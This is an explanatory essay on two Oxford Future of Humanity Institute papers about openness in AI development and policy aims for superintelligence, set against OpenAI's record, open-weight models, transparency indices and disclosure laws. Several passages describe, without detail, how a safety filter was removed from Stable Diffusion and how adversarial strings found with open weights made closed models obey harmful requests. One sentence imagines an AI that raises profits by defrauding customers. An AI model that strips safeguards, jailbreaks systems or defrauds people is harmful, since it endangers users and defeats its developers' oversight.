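# Openness in AI development and policy aims for superintelligence: the Oxford papers of 2016–2017 and OpenAI

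## The two Oxford papers and the questions they asked

In 2016 researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute wrote two papers about the politics of advanced artificial intelligence. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom asked whether the world gains or loses when AI developers share their work, a choice every developer faces. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn asked what policy should aim for if the world is approaching superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability across nearly all fields. Those aims could be used to judge whether developers should share their work, among many other choices.

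Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, reported the launch in December 2015 of OpenAI, a non-profit company with a billion dollars of initial funding. A few months later, Bostrom remarked in the openness paper that openness was part of the new company's brand. OpenAI has since become one of the leading AI developers and much less open. Its record is evidence about whether the Oxford arguments were sound and whether OpenAI acted as Bostrom and colleagues advised. Whether the papers influenced OpenAI is a separate question, since a company can do what an academic recommends without having read the recommendation.

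### The institute and the book behind the papers

Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, at first for three years. The short history on its website describes it as a group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists who studied big-picture questions about human civilization, with some shelter from ordinary academic pressures. Anders Sandberg (2024) gives a longer inside account in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and admits that it is not unbiased. In the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants paid for it.

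AI became the main subject more or less by accident. Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a research project and then into a book of its own, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in 2014.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, condenses the book's central story. Once engineers build a machine as intelligent as we are, it can soon design a smarter version of itself, which can design a smarter one still, until the resulting system exceeds us as far as we exceed a mouse. There is no special reason to expect such a system to share human goals. This rests on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, the principle that an agent's capability and its goals are independent of each other, so a brilliant machine could pursue a worthless or terrible end. If that is right, people need to work out how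 to control such a machine before anyone builds it.

The book sold more than 250,000 copies and was translated into 31 languages, according to *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a case study the University of Oxford wrote for a national assessment of research. Because Oxford wrote it to demonstrate impact, its broader statements about changed public understanding call for more caution than the sales figures. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, disputed the book's conclusion. He granted that AI presents problems nobody can currently solve, but objected that we can rationally expect to solve some unsolved problems, and that this matters before anyone calls for delay. The two Oxford papers start from the book's picture and examine what follows for openness and policy, without reopening that dispute.

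The Future of Humanity Institute had about 24 people by the end of 2016, including research associates and support staff, according to its *Annual Review 2016* (2016). Its researchers met weekly with colleagues from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to discuss technical safety. In the openness paper, Bostrom thanks DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments and discussion. Dafoe was then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, and Flynn managed research projects at the institute. They also set up a research group on the global politics of AI. Dafoe moved to Oxford in September 2018 and led the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began that year inside the institute.

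The institute closed on 16 April 2024. It reported that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The Centre for the Governance of AI carried on as an independent organisation, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

### The basic concepts

Bostrom judges openness in the long run by its effect on two problems. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. A company has failed at control if it tells its AI to raise profits and the AI does so by defrauding customers. The *political problem* is how to ensure that whoever is empowered by advanced AI uses it for the common good. Solving the control problem can make the political problem worse, as when a junta owns an AI that obeys its every order.

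The University of Oxford's case study blurs this distinction by describing the control problem as making superintelligence beneficial to humanity instead of harmful. Under Bostrom's narrower definition, an AI that faithfully serves a malicious designer is under control. The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about openness, because publishing source code could easily help with one problem while making the other harder.

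An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition covers outcomes that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Bostrom's examples from outside AI include nuclear war and synthetic biology. He sets aside natural dangers such as asteroids because he considers the chance of one striking in the relevant period too small to matter.

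A *singleton* is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world government with the power to enforce its decisions, because either could settle disputes at the global level. In a *multipolar outcome*, several independent powers hold advanced AI. For example, the United States, China and a few large companies might have systems of similar strength, with none able to overrule the rest. Someone can therefore fear that a small group will seize control of the future and still hope for a singleton, and Bostrom is careful to distinguish those two possibilities.

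The last pair of concepts concerns whose welfare counts. Bostrom uses *person-affecting view* for a view that gives people now alive priority over possible future generations. (Philosophers also use the term for a wider family of theories, which hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone.) An *impersonal view* counts welfare equally, no matter who has it or when.

Choosing between a person-affecting and an impersonal view can reverse a decision. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that waiting ten years for superintelligence would cut the chance that it kills everyone by one percentage point. Bostrom notes that almost 1 percent of the human population dies each year, so a little under a tenth of the people now alive would die during the wait. They would miss whatever superintelligence could have done for them, which Bostrom thinks might include a vastly longer life. On a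 person-affecting view, that loss outweighs one point of safety, and waiting looks like a mistake. On an impersonal view, waiting looks plainly right, because the added safety protects every generation that might ever live and a ten-year delay is trivial by comparison. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about openness and still disagree about whether it is desirable, if one cares mainly about speed and the other mainly about survival.

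### What the authors claimed

Bostrom used "openness", unless he stated otherwise, to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely. He asked whether somewhat more openness than developers practised in 2016 would make the long-term effects of AI better or worse. He expected mostly good effects in the near term. His long-term worry was that sharing science and code would bring competitors closer together near the end of the race to superintelligence, when the leader might need time to make a system safe. Openness about safety techniques and a project's goals seemed good to him on either view of whose welfare counts.

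Bostrom thought that definitive answers to such questions were usually impossible. He aimed to set out relevant considerations, since he knew of no academic work that addressed the subject directly. He wrote that his conclusions "remain tentative and preliminary", and acknowledged in a footnote that many points he covered in a few words could each fill a separate analysis. He also left out the private advantages of openness to a laboratory, such as prestige and easier recruitment, because his subject was what is good for the world. This limits the paper's use in judging a company, since it doesn't assess the business reasons a laboratory might have to publish or to stop publishing.

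The policy paper rests on the large assumption that superintelligence will arrive this century. Bostrom and colleagues state that they will not argue that this is plausible or probable. They imagine cheap machines that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and economic growth that speeds up by perhaps several orders of magnitude. A footnote mentions surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, but Bostrom and colleagues do not rely on these surveys. They invite readers who think the premise is mistaken to treat the paper as an intellectual exercise.

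Because the paper's argument is conditional, showing that superintelligence is centuries away would mean that the conclusions are not needed yet, but it would not refute the reasoning. To do that, a critic has to grant the premise and show that the policy aims do not follow from it.

The paper calls those aims *policy desiderata*, meaning properties that policy should have to a greater degree because superintelligence is coming. It groups them under efficiency, allocation, population and process. It derives them by a "vector field approach", which works out the direction in which policy should shift from many different political starting points, without choosing among them. The paper does not claim that its list is complete, and it leaves the design of concrete policies to others. It uses "policy" to include the plans of technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations as well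 as the acts of states, so it applies to a company like OpenAI as directly as to a government.

### Versions and dates

Both papers went through more than one version, and anyone who asks what OpenAI could have learned from them needs the order of events.

Bostrom finished the openness paper in April 2016, according to the institute's annual review. It was public by 4 May, when O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) linked to the PDF. It appeared as the institute's Technical Report 2016-1, which runs to 26 pages (Bostrom, 2016). According to Oxford's record of Bostrom (2017), *Global Policy* accepted the paper on 25 November 2016 and put it online on 9 February 2017. The printed article followed in the May 2017 issue. The journal text repeats the report almost word for word. It adds a box of four policy implications, shortens the last heading from "Conclusion and recommendations" to "Conclusions",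 and thanks one more person, Miles Brundage, who joined the institute in 2016. Current copies have "2019" at the foot of the page because the publisher added a missing funding note in August of that year. The argument dates from the spring of 2016, about four months after OpenAI's launch, so it cannot have shaped the launch, though the 2014 book could have.

The institute released the policy paper in December 2016 as a working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) labelled that text version 3.4, which suggests that earlier drafts existed, though it is unclear when they began to circulate or among whom. In 2018 they revised the paper heavily and changed its title, first to *Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* and then to *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach*. The text under the last title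 is version 4.3. Oxford University Press published the paper in 2020 as a chapter of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) kept the same four headings.

The best guide to what changed is a reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*. Its writer dates the revision to late 2018 and looked at both versions, but did not compare them section by section. The 2016 version only hinted at the vector field approach, while the revision names it in the title and explains it at length. The revision also has a new opening and renames the fourth group of aims from "Mode" to "Process". That group now has three aims instead of one, which was "Responsibility and wisdom".

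The abstract's opening also changed. The 2016 version began by stating that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century", while the 2018 version began with its "speculative prospect". The refusal to argue for the premise is therefore at least sharper in the revision, and may be new.

These differences limit what can be inferred from the 2018 version. If OpenAI did something in 2017 that resembles a passage in its process section, that passage may not yet have existed, so the resemblance is not evidence that OpenAI took the idea from the paper. The main aims under the other three headings are more likely to have been in the earlier version, since the writer of the summary found little new outside the opening and the process section, but people now read them in the 2018 wording.

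## The kinds of openness and what outsiders gain from each

A laboratory can publish its safety methods but keep its code private, so Bostrom treats openness as a vector, a set of separate quantities that can each be larger or smaller. In 2016 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their work at conferences and posted papers online, but only sometimes released source code with them. Even the most open laboratory could have been much more open. Bostrom imagines one that keeps webcams and microphones running so that outsiders can follow research conversations and management meetings, or that hires out its employees to help other groups with similar problems. A company that gives up trade secrets may still patent its inventions, which lets anyone read about them but restricts who may use them.

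### Bostrom's verdict on each kind

Separating the kinds of openness is useful only if a developer can disclose one without revealing much about the others. Where that is possible, Bostrom thinks the right policy may differ for each.

| Kind of openness | What the developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Algorithms, scientific models and ideas | Good in the near term, risky close to superintelligence | Useful techniques spread sooner, but rivals draw level |
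| Source code | Programs and development platforms | Same as for science | Free software helps many users, but rivals can build on it |
| Data | Valuable data sets | Much the same as for code | Privacy is an added problem |
| Safety techniques | Control methods and analyses of risk | Good, if little else leaks out with them | Every developer can use them |
| Capabilities and expectations | What systems can do now and what the developer expects next | Mixed | Society can prepare, but racing may get worse |
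| Goals, plans and governance | What a project is for and who makes its decisions | Generally good | Projects with widely attractive goals gain support and trust |

The effect of openness about science and code depends on how far off superintelligence is. If it is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today will have spread widely by the final stage anyway, so publishing it now does little to make the race closer at the end. Bostrom discusses data only in a footnote, where he says that many data sets serve a single application and do little for AI research in general. That view now looks mistaken, because language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get their general abilities largely from enormous collections of text.

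Bostrom approves of openness about goals because a company that expects to share in the benefits even if a rival wins has less reason to skip safety work to get ahead. But competitors have to believe the stated goals, and a mission statement is easy to write. Bostrom also suggests stronger commitments, such as holding stock in one another's companies and running joint research ventures.

A few months after Bostrom's paper came out, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna simplified his list and subdivided part of it. Her essay for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, *Clopen AI* (Krakovna 2016), divides information about AI development into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). She reads Bostrom as favouring openness about strategic information in both the short and the long term. This slightly oversimplifies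 his view, since she counts forecasts as strategic and his verdict on them was mixed.

Her own contribution concerns the technical half. She thought papers and data were more essential to research than code, and less dangerous, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from a description. She also thought it would be extremely unsafe to release all the code needed to run a human-level AI, but a mistake to release none. As a compromise, a developer could publish the code for the objective function, which specifies what the system is meant to achieve, and withhold the optimisation code, which determines how it gets there. The public could then check whose values the system serves.

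Current language models fit this proposal poorly. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers first train a model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text and then steer it towards answers that people rate highly. Publishing the training objective as code would reveal almost nothing to the public about values, because the ratings express them. To achieve what Krakovna wanted, a developer would have to publish the instructions its raters follow.

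Reddel (2020), in *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, extends the scheme to eleven dimensions, including development tools, the timing of a release and who receives it. Reddel recommends maximal openness about safety techniques, organisational goals and ethics boards, and minimal openness about science, code, data and tools. This is stricter than Bostrom's position, which saw little long-term downside to publishing science early. Reddel's reason is that the field could drift into complete openness, which would be very hard to reverse.

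### Model weights and degrees of access

None of these lists has an entry for model weights, which are now central to the argument about openness. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how a finished model turns an input into an output.

Seger and colleagues explain that source code alone is not enough to run an AI system, though it is enough for ordinary software. An AI system has training code, which adjusts the weights, and inference code, which runs the finished model, and a developer can release either without the other. Anyone who has the weights and the model's basic structure can write inference code fairly easily, or ask a chatbot to write it. Someone who has only the training code still has to pay for the training, and the computing for a leading model cost 10 to 100 million dollars in 2023.

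Bostrom expected that if everyone had the same algorithms and code, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. A model's weights are the product of both, so publishing them gives anyone with hardware that can run the model the benefit of the original developer's computing power and data. It doesn't give them what they would need to train the next model.

Weights are also easy to copy, and a developer can't recall them once they are out. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them to the public within about a week. Anyone with a copy can also remove protections. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code.

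Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts what a developer might release into three groups: the model itself, including its weights; material that helps outsiders analyse risk, such as training data and test results; and material that helps them replicate the model, such as training code and settings. She also arranges access to the system along a gradient of six levels.

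| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only what the developer chooses to show | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Get more access over time while the developer studies the risks | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter requests and read or view the results | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own programs and sometimes adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
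| Downloadable | Run, examine and alter the model on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and the rest of the process | BLOOM |

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software use a model that stays on the developer's servers. Bostrom's scheme concerns which information a laboratory gives away, while Solaiman's concerns how much an outsider can do with one system. A laboratory could rank high on one and low on the other, for example by publishing all its ideas but letting nobody use its models.

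A year earlier, Toby Shevlane, also at Oxford, had explained why such a gap can be desirable in *Structured Access* (2022), a paper on which Bostrom and Dafoe both commented. Shevlane points out that a model is both a file and a tool, so anyone who has the file can use the tool however they like. A developer that keeps the file and lets people use the tool remotely can set rules, watch for violations and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Some laboratories that print DNA to order similarly screen requests and keep control of the printer.

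Shevlane argues that withholding selected pieces of information can't achieve the same thing. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction, and everyone else couldn't use it at all. He thinks no amount of technical information enables only the good uses of a system. If he is right, sorting information into kinds will not be enough to manage a model's risks, and the terms on which people use the model deserve as much attention.

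### Hard cases

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, often without its training data or code. It doesn't fit neatly into Bostrom's categories, because the weights are not source code and do not explain the science, and the data may stay private. Yet an outsider who has the weights can do much more than one who has read every paper about the model. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), weights are enough to evaluate and compare models and to answer many questions in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Studying the influence of training data often requires the data or copies of the model saved during training. An outsider might therefore find the internal pattern behind a harmful answer but be unable to trace it to the training documents that caused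 it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also concedes that weights alone do not allow anyone to reproduce the training from start to finish. Few releases go beyond weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium, one of the exceptions outside that group, released its model's weights, data and training code together.

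In the reverse case, a developer sells access to a system through an interface but publishes no code, data or weights. The system is closed by Bostrom's shorthand definition, but customers can find out a good deal about what it does, which gives them some openness about capabilities. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined how much research this access allows in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They collected 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted the ways researchers had used the models into eight types.

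Five of the eight types of use were possible only with the model's weights. Two more, examining a model's internals and fine-tuning it (training it further on new material), mostly required them. Only prompting, which means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs, worked equally well without the weights, and researchers with closed models did almost nothing else. Those researchers also risked losing access to the model they were studying, since a developer can retire it and make earlier findings impossible to replicate. Miller and colleagues chose papers to see what kinds of use exist, so the counts do not show how common each kind is. The sample also covers research in general, not just safety research.

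Many safety tests need only prompting, and an interface could offer more than it usually does. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher could send the developer a program for analysing the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. This comes close to what Bostrom wanted, which was for external researchers to contribute to safety if they could do so without the developer disclosing too much sensitive information. The arrangement's weakness is that the developer decides who gets access.

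Learning from human feedback is also hard to place in a single category. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they like. This makes the model more likely to be helpful and less likely to be abusive, so the method is both a safety technique and a way to improve the product. Bostrom approved of sharing safety techniques as long as this did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness, but nobody can publish this one without also publishing the commercial improvement.

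His reasoning still offers some guidance. He feared that safety measures might slow a system down or limit what it can do, so that a developer in a close race could not use them without falling behind. But competitors have every reason to adopt a measure that improves their products, so sharing it will spread whatever safety it provides and also strengthen every system that uses it. Whether sharing it is worthwhile depends on how much protection it gives in the most capable systems, not on whether it is called a safety technique.

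### The argument from wider engagement

Bostrom's main long-term argument in favour of openness about technical work is that it lets outsiders take part. The argument has five steps:

1. Outside experts cannot directly work on making an AI system safer unless they have access to it.
2. The same access lets them make the system more effective. If it helped both kinds of work equally, openness would just speed everything up.
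3. Safety work may gain more from outsiders, because groupthink and other biases distort judgements about safety more than judgements about capability.
4. Outsiders may also devote a larger share of their effort to safety. Safety is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, whereas a system's developers have private reasons to make it more effective.
5. Openness would then raise the share of AI work that goes into safety, and with it the chance of solving the control problem in time.

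Either the claim about bias or the claim about motives would be enough to break the tie. The claim about bias depends on feedback. A team that overrates its system's ability to translate Finnish will soon find out, but one that overrates its system's safety may not find out until the system meets a situation that nobody tested. Bostrom draws a comparison with the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists from a neighbouring field question the flu researchers who do the work. He presents the claim about bias as speculation, which seems about right given its strength.

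His paper also gives reasons to think the opposite. In his discussion of speed, he writes that researchers already share safety work fairly freely, so it has less to gain from further openness than other AI research does. He adds in a footnote that safety work may be harder to divide among many scattered contributors. He does not directly weigh these points against the claim that safety work gains more from outsiders, but they make the case for wider engagement weaker than it looks on its own.

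There is now plenty of evidence on access, though little of it concerns safety alone. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Among the 2026 papers that used several families of models, which Dunivin treats as a rough sign of research on AI itself, 87.2 percent included an open-weight family, compared with 44.0 percent of papers that used only one family. Dunivin warns against taking this as a general turn towards open science, because Alibaba's Qwen models account for half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers and researchers at Chinese institutions choose open weights much more often than others do.

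Those researchers are working with systems close behind the best. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Much safety research apparently doesn't need the best systems. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* rates safety papers by how much they depend on the capabilities of AI models. The share that depended on frontier models, the most capable of their time, was 6.5 percent in 2023 and 1.9 percent in 2025. Among the most cited quarter of papers, the share was 7.3 percent. So outsiders need some capable model to study, but usually not the newest one, which weakens the argument for opening the leading systems in particular.

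What outsiders learn from one model can carry over to others. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers had found a weakness in models whose weights they could not access, but they had also produced an attack that others could copy.

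The claim about motives depends on whether safety researchers make up a larger share of the outsiders than of the laboratory's own researchers. Suppose 10 of a laboratory's 100 researchers work on safety. If publication brings in 50 outsiders and 10 of them work on safety, the overall share rises from 10 to about 13 percent. If only 2 of the 50 do, it falls to 8 percent.

When Bostrom wrote, outsiders did not look like a promising source of safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences and found only 9 among the 2,701 papers accepted in 2019, or 0.3 percent. In 2026 there were 999, or 8.3 percent. Most of this growth came from researchers with no known link to the safety organisations and funders that the study tracked. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 had such a link.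 An AI model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the line between safety papers and others is rough.

The rise makes Bostrom's claim more believable than it was in 2016, but doesn't establish it, because there is no matching figure for the share of effort that companies devote to safety internally. More than nine in ten of the accepted papers were still about something other than safety, and a developer that opens its system to the whole research community gives access to the people who wrote those papers too.

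Bostrom notes that the argument can reverse if a group really is exceptionally altruistic and careful about safety, because letting in less conscientious outsiders then dilutes its efforts. Contributors have motives besides altruism, and may prefer to work on capabilities because it shows off their skills or is more fun. But he warns in a footnote that most groups will think they are exceptional in this way whether or not they are, so the exception is easy to use as a rationalisation. If a laboratory gives its own good character as a reason for secrecy, outsiders would need access to check that claim.

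### Capabilities and the risk of nationalisation

Outsiders need far less technical detail to prepare for AI than to work on it. If a developer discloses what its systems can do and what it expects them to do next, governments and other institutions can plan, and funders can put more money into the control problem when the danger looks close. Bostrom thinks this foresight is probably good on balance, though disclosing capabilities may also intensify racing among developers.

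Openness about capabilities would also make nationalisation easier, because a government that wants to take over a leading project has to know which project to seize and when. Openness about science and code has the opposite effect, because it spreads the ability to build advanced AI across many groups and countries and leaves less for any government to seize. Bostrom says that whether nationalisation would be bad depends partly on who would control advanced AI otherwise.

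Openness can also vary in its audience. Bostrom describes a technocratic worry that wide public debate would produce more anger than understanding, as it arguably did over genetically modified crops in Europe. Supporters of direct democracy would answer that programmers, executives and officials should not settle such important matters among themselves. Bostrom takes no side, and his verdict of "mixed" would apply both to a developer that briefs regulators in detail but tells the public little and to one that publishes everything.

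### What companies disclose and what laws require

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated thirteen companies on topics ranging from training data to the social effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies, but some companies did become more secretive. Meta, for instance, published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025).

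Publishing weights turned out to be a poor predictor of other kinds of openness. Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. These last three are among the most influential open developers, and they do nearly the reverse of what Bostrom advised for the long term, since they give away a powerful technical product but say little about how they work. The comparison is loose because the index also covers matters he never considered, such as energy use.

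Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. For open-weight models, a useful test also has to account for users who alter the model after downloading it. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four approaches for evaluating such models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. This gap is serious because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters.

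Some governments now make disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will assess and limit serious risks, and to report safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the requirements of both laws.

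These duties mainly require openness about safety techniques and governance, the kinds Bostrom favoured. They do little to widen engagement, which was one of his arguments for openness, because an outsider who reads a safety framework learns what a company has promised to do but still needs access to the model to find out whether it is safe.

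## Whether openness speeds up AI, and whether speed is good

An outsider who gets access to an AI system can improve it as well as check it, so openness may bring advanced AI closer. Bostrom asks separately whether openness makes AI develop and spread faster and whether that would be desirable. The first question is mostly about innovation economics, while the answer to the second depends on how far ahead one looks and whose welfare counts.

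### The economics of giving ideas away

In the short term, openness speeds up the use of AI. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it, and a copy costs almost nothing, so a laboratory that shares what it already has lets more people benefit immediately. Bostrom expected this effect to be small because so much AI research was already public.

Over a longer period, openness may also change how much new research companies fund. The effect depends on whether a general rule forces everyone to be open or one developer chooses to be. For the case where a law or a strong professional norm pushes all developers to publish, Bostrom points to a trade-off that economists trace to Joseph Schumpeter's work of 1942. A company with a monopoly on an idea charges more than the idea costs to supply, so fewer people use it than could benefit. But the prospect of that profit also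 motivates companies to fund the research. Removing the monopoly makes existing ideas cheaper to use, which improves static efficiency, but may lead to fewer new ideas later, which would reduce dynamic efficiency.

Companies would still have some reasons to invest under such a rule. They do original research partly to build absorptive capacity, the skill they need to understand and use other people's discoveries. Copying takes time and effort, so an inventor has a head start even after publishing, and can sometimes profit from being the first to know that something has become possible. An inventor may also own a complementary asset, which gains value from the new idea. Bostrom's example is a mining company that works out how to reach its own difficult ore and profits even if other mines copy the technique. Researchers also want to show their skill to peers and future employers. This motive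 is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, which is one reason laboratories let their staff publish.

The argument from complementary assets has held up well. Alibaba gives away the weights of its Qwen models and sells the cloud computing to run them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that when companies release weights, their frameworks often become industry standards, as was happening with Meta's Llama. The head start looks weaker than it did in 2016, at least for developers that publish weights, because nobody has to reimplement a finished model.

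Openness would also remove some obstacles to research. Inventors would no longer have to negotiate over overlapping patents, and laboratories would waste less effort on problems that another laboratory had already solved in secret. Because openness could both help and hinder research, Bostrom thought there might be no general answer to whether a rule favouring it would speed up progress. He added that a rule that slowed progress slightly could still be worth having, since existing tools would reach more people, but that the losses from a large slowdown would eventually outweigh that gain.

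The case for one developer's voluntary openness is stronger. If a single laboratory publishes more than is good for its profits, other companies can still keep secrets and file patents, so the incentive problem mostly goes away. Bostrom assumes here that the laboratory would otherwise have spent the lost profits on consumption rather than research, but he also cites a model in which such openness backfires.

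The model comes from Saint-Paul (2002), *Growth Effects of non Proprietary Innovation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2003. Commercial inventors own their inventions and charge monopoly prices, while philanthropists give away the blueprints for theirs, so those goods sell for what they cost to make. The cheaper goods take sales from the commercial ones, which makes commercial invention less profitable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that companies produce 100 inventions a year and philanthropists add 10. If the lost profits lead companies to produce 15 fewer, the total falls to 95. Saint-Paul finds that free inventions raise growth at first but can lower it in the long run, and can leave people worse off. The damage is greater if philanthropy draws people away from other productive work, if the free goods suit customers less well, or if philanthropists sometimes reinvent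 a product already on sale.

The harm occurs only for some values of the model's parameters, and Bostrom refers to critics of the model in a footnote, so the model shows that the harm is possible, not that it is likely. The model also fits the non-profit OpenAI of 2015 better than most of today's open developers, which are companies that sell something else. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* treats the degree of openness as one of the choices competing firms make.

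Bostrom's best guess was that a philanthropic funder would speed up progress more by publishing its research, if that research was on theory or better methods. He made an exception for products that compete directly with commercial ones. An open-weight chatbot is much more like those products than like research on theory or methods, so his guess supports releasing finished models less than it supports publishing papers.

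The timing of disclosure also matters. Boudreau and Lakhani, whose 2015 paper Bostrom cites on a different point, ran a field experiment in computational biology. They compared innovators who disclosed intermediate solutions with innovators who disclosed only finished ones. Early disclosure steered people effectively towards improving existing approaches, but they experimented less and searched a narrower range of possibilities. If AI research works the same way, openness could speed up progress along the current path and delay the discovery of a better one.

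### How much methods and secrets changed the pace

Bostrom's conclusion about speed rests on the premise that somewhat more openness would change the pace of AI only modestly. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide some data on this. They analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, to separate the effects of computing power, methods shared across the field, and each developer's own advantages.

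Between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements in shared methods cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5. But in the same data, the computing that went into the best models grew about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to computing. If they are right, publishing or hiding algorithms can change when the most capable systems arrive, but probably not by much.

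Methods matter more below the frontier. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute the drop about equally to shared and proprietary techniques. Openness therefore seems to do more to reduce the computing that existing abilities require than to create new abilities, much as Bostrom's short-term argument suggests.

These figures may understate what openness contributed, for two reasons. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, before the data begin. Published successes may also have persuaded investors to pay for the computing. On the other hand, the 7.5-fold figure covers every improvement the field came to share, including ones that spread through leaks or that several laboratories discovered separately.

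The data also end just as a new kind of model was replacing older ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first version of o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The research group Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year on its index of capabilities, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. So a new method can matter a great deal at the frontier, and OpenAI had not published this one.

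The method behind o1 did not stay secret for long. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's release, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* described as the true replication of o1. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before releasing o1, though. Rivals learned from that release that the approach worked, so they did not have to take the risk of finding out themselves.

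Some researchers at OpenAI reportedly believed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers denied copying reasoning examples from those models, but accepted that a model trained on the web will have absorbed some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was not completely sure, but thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 were evidence against the suspicion.

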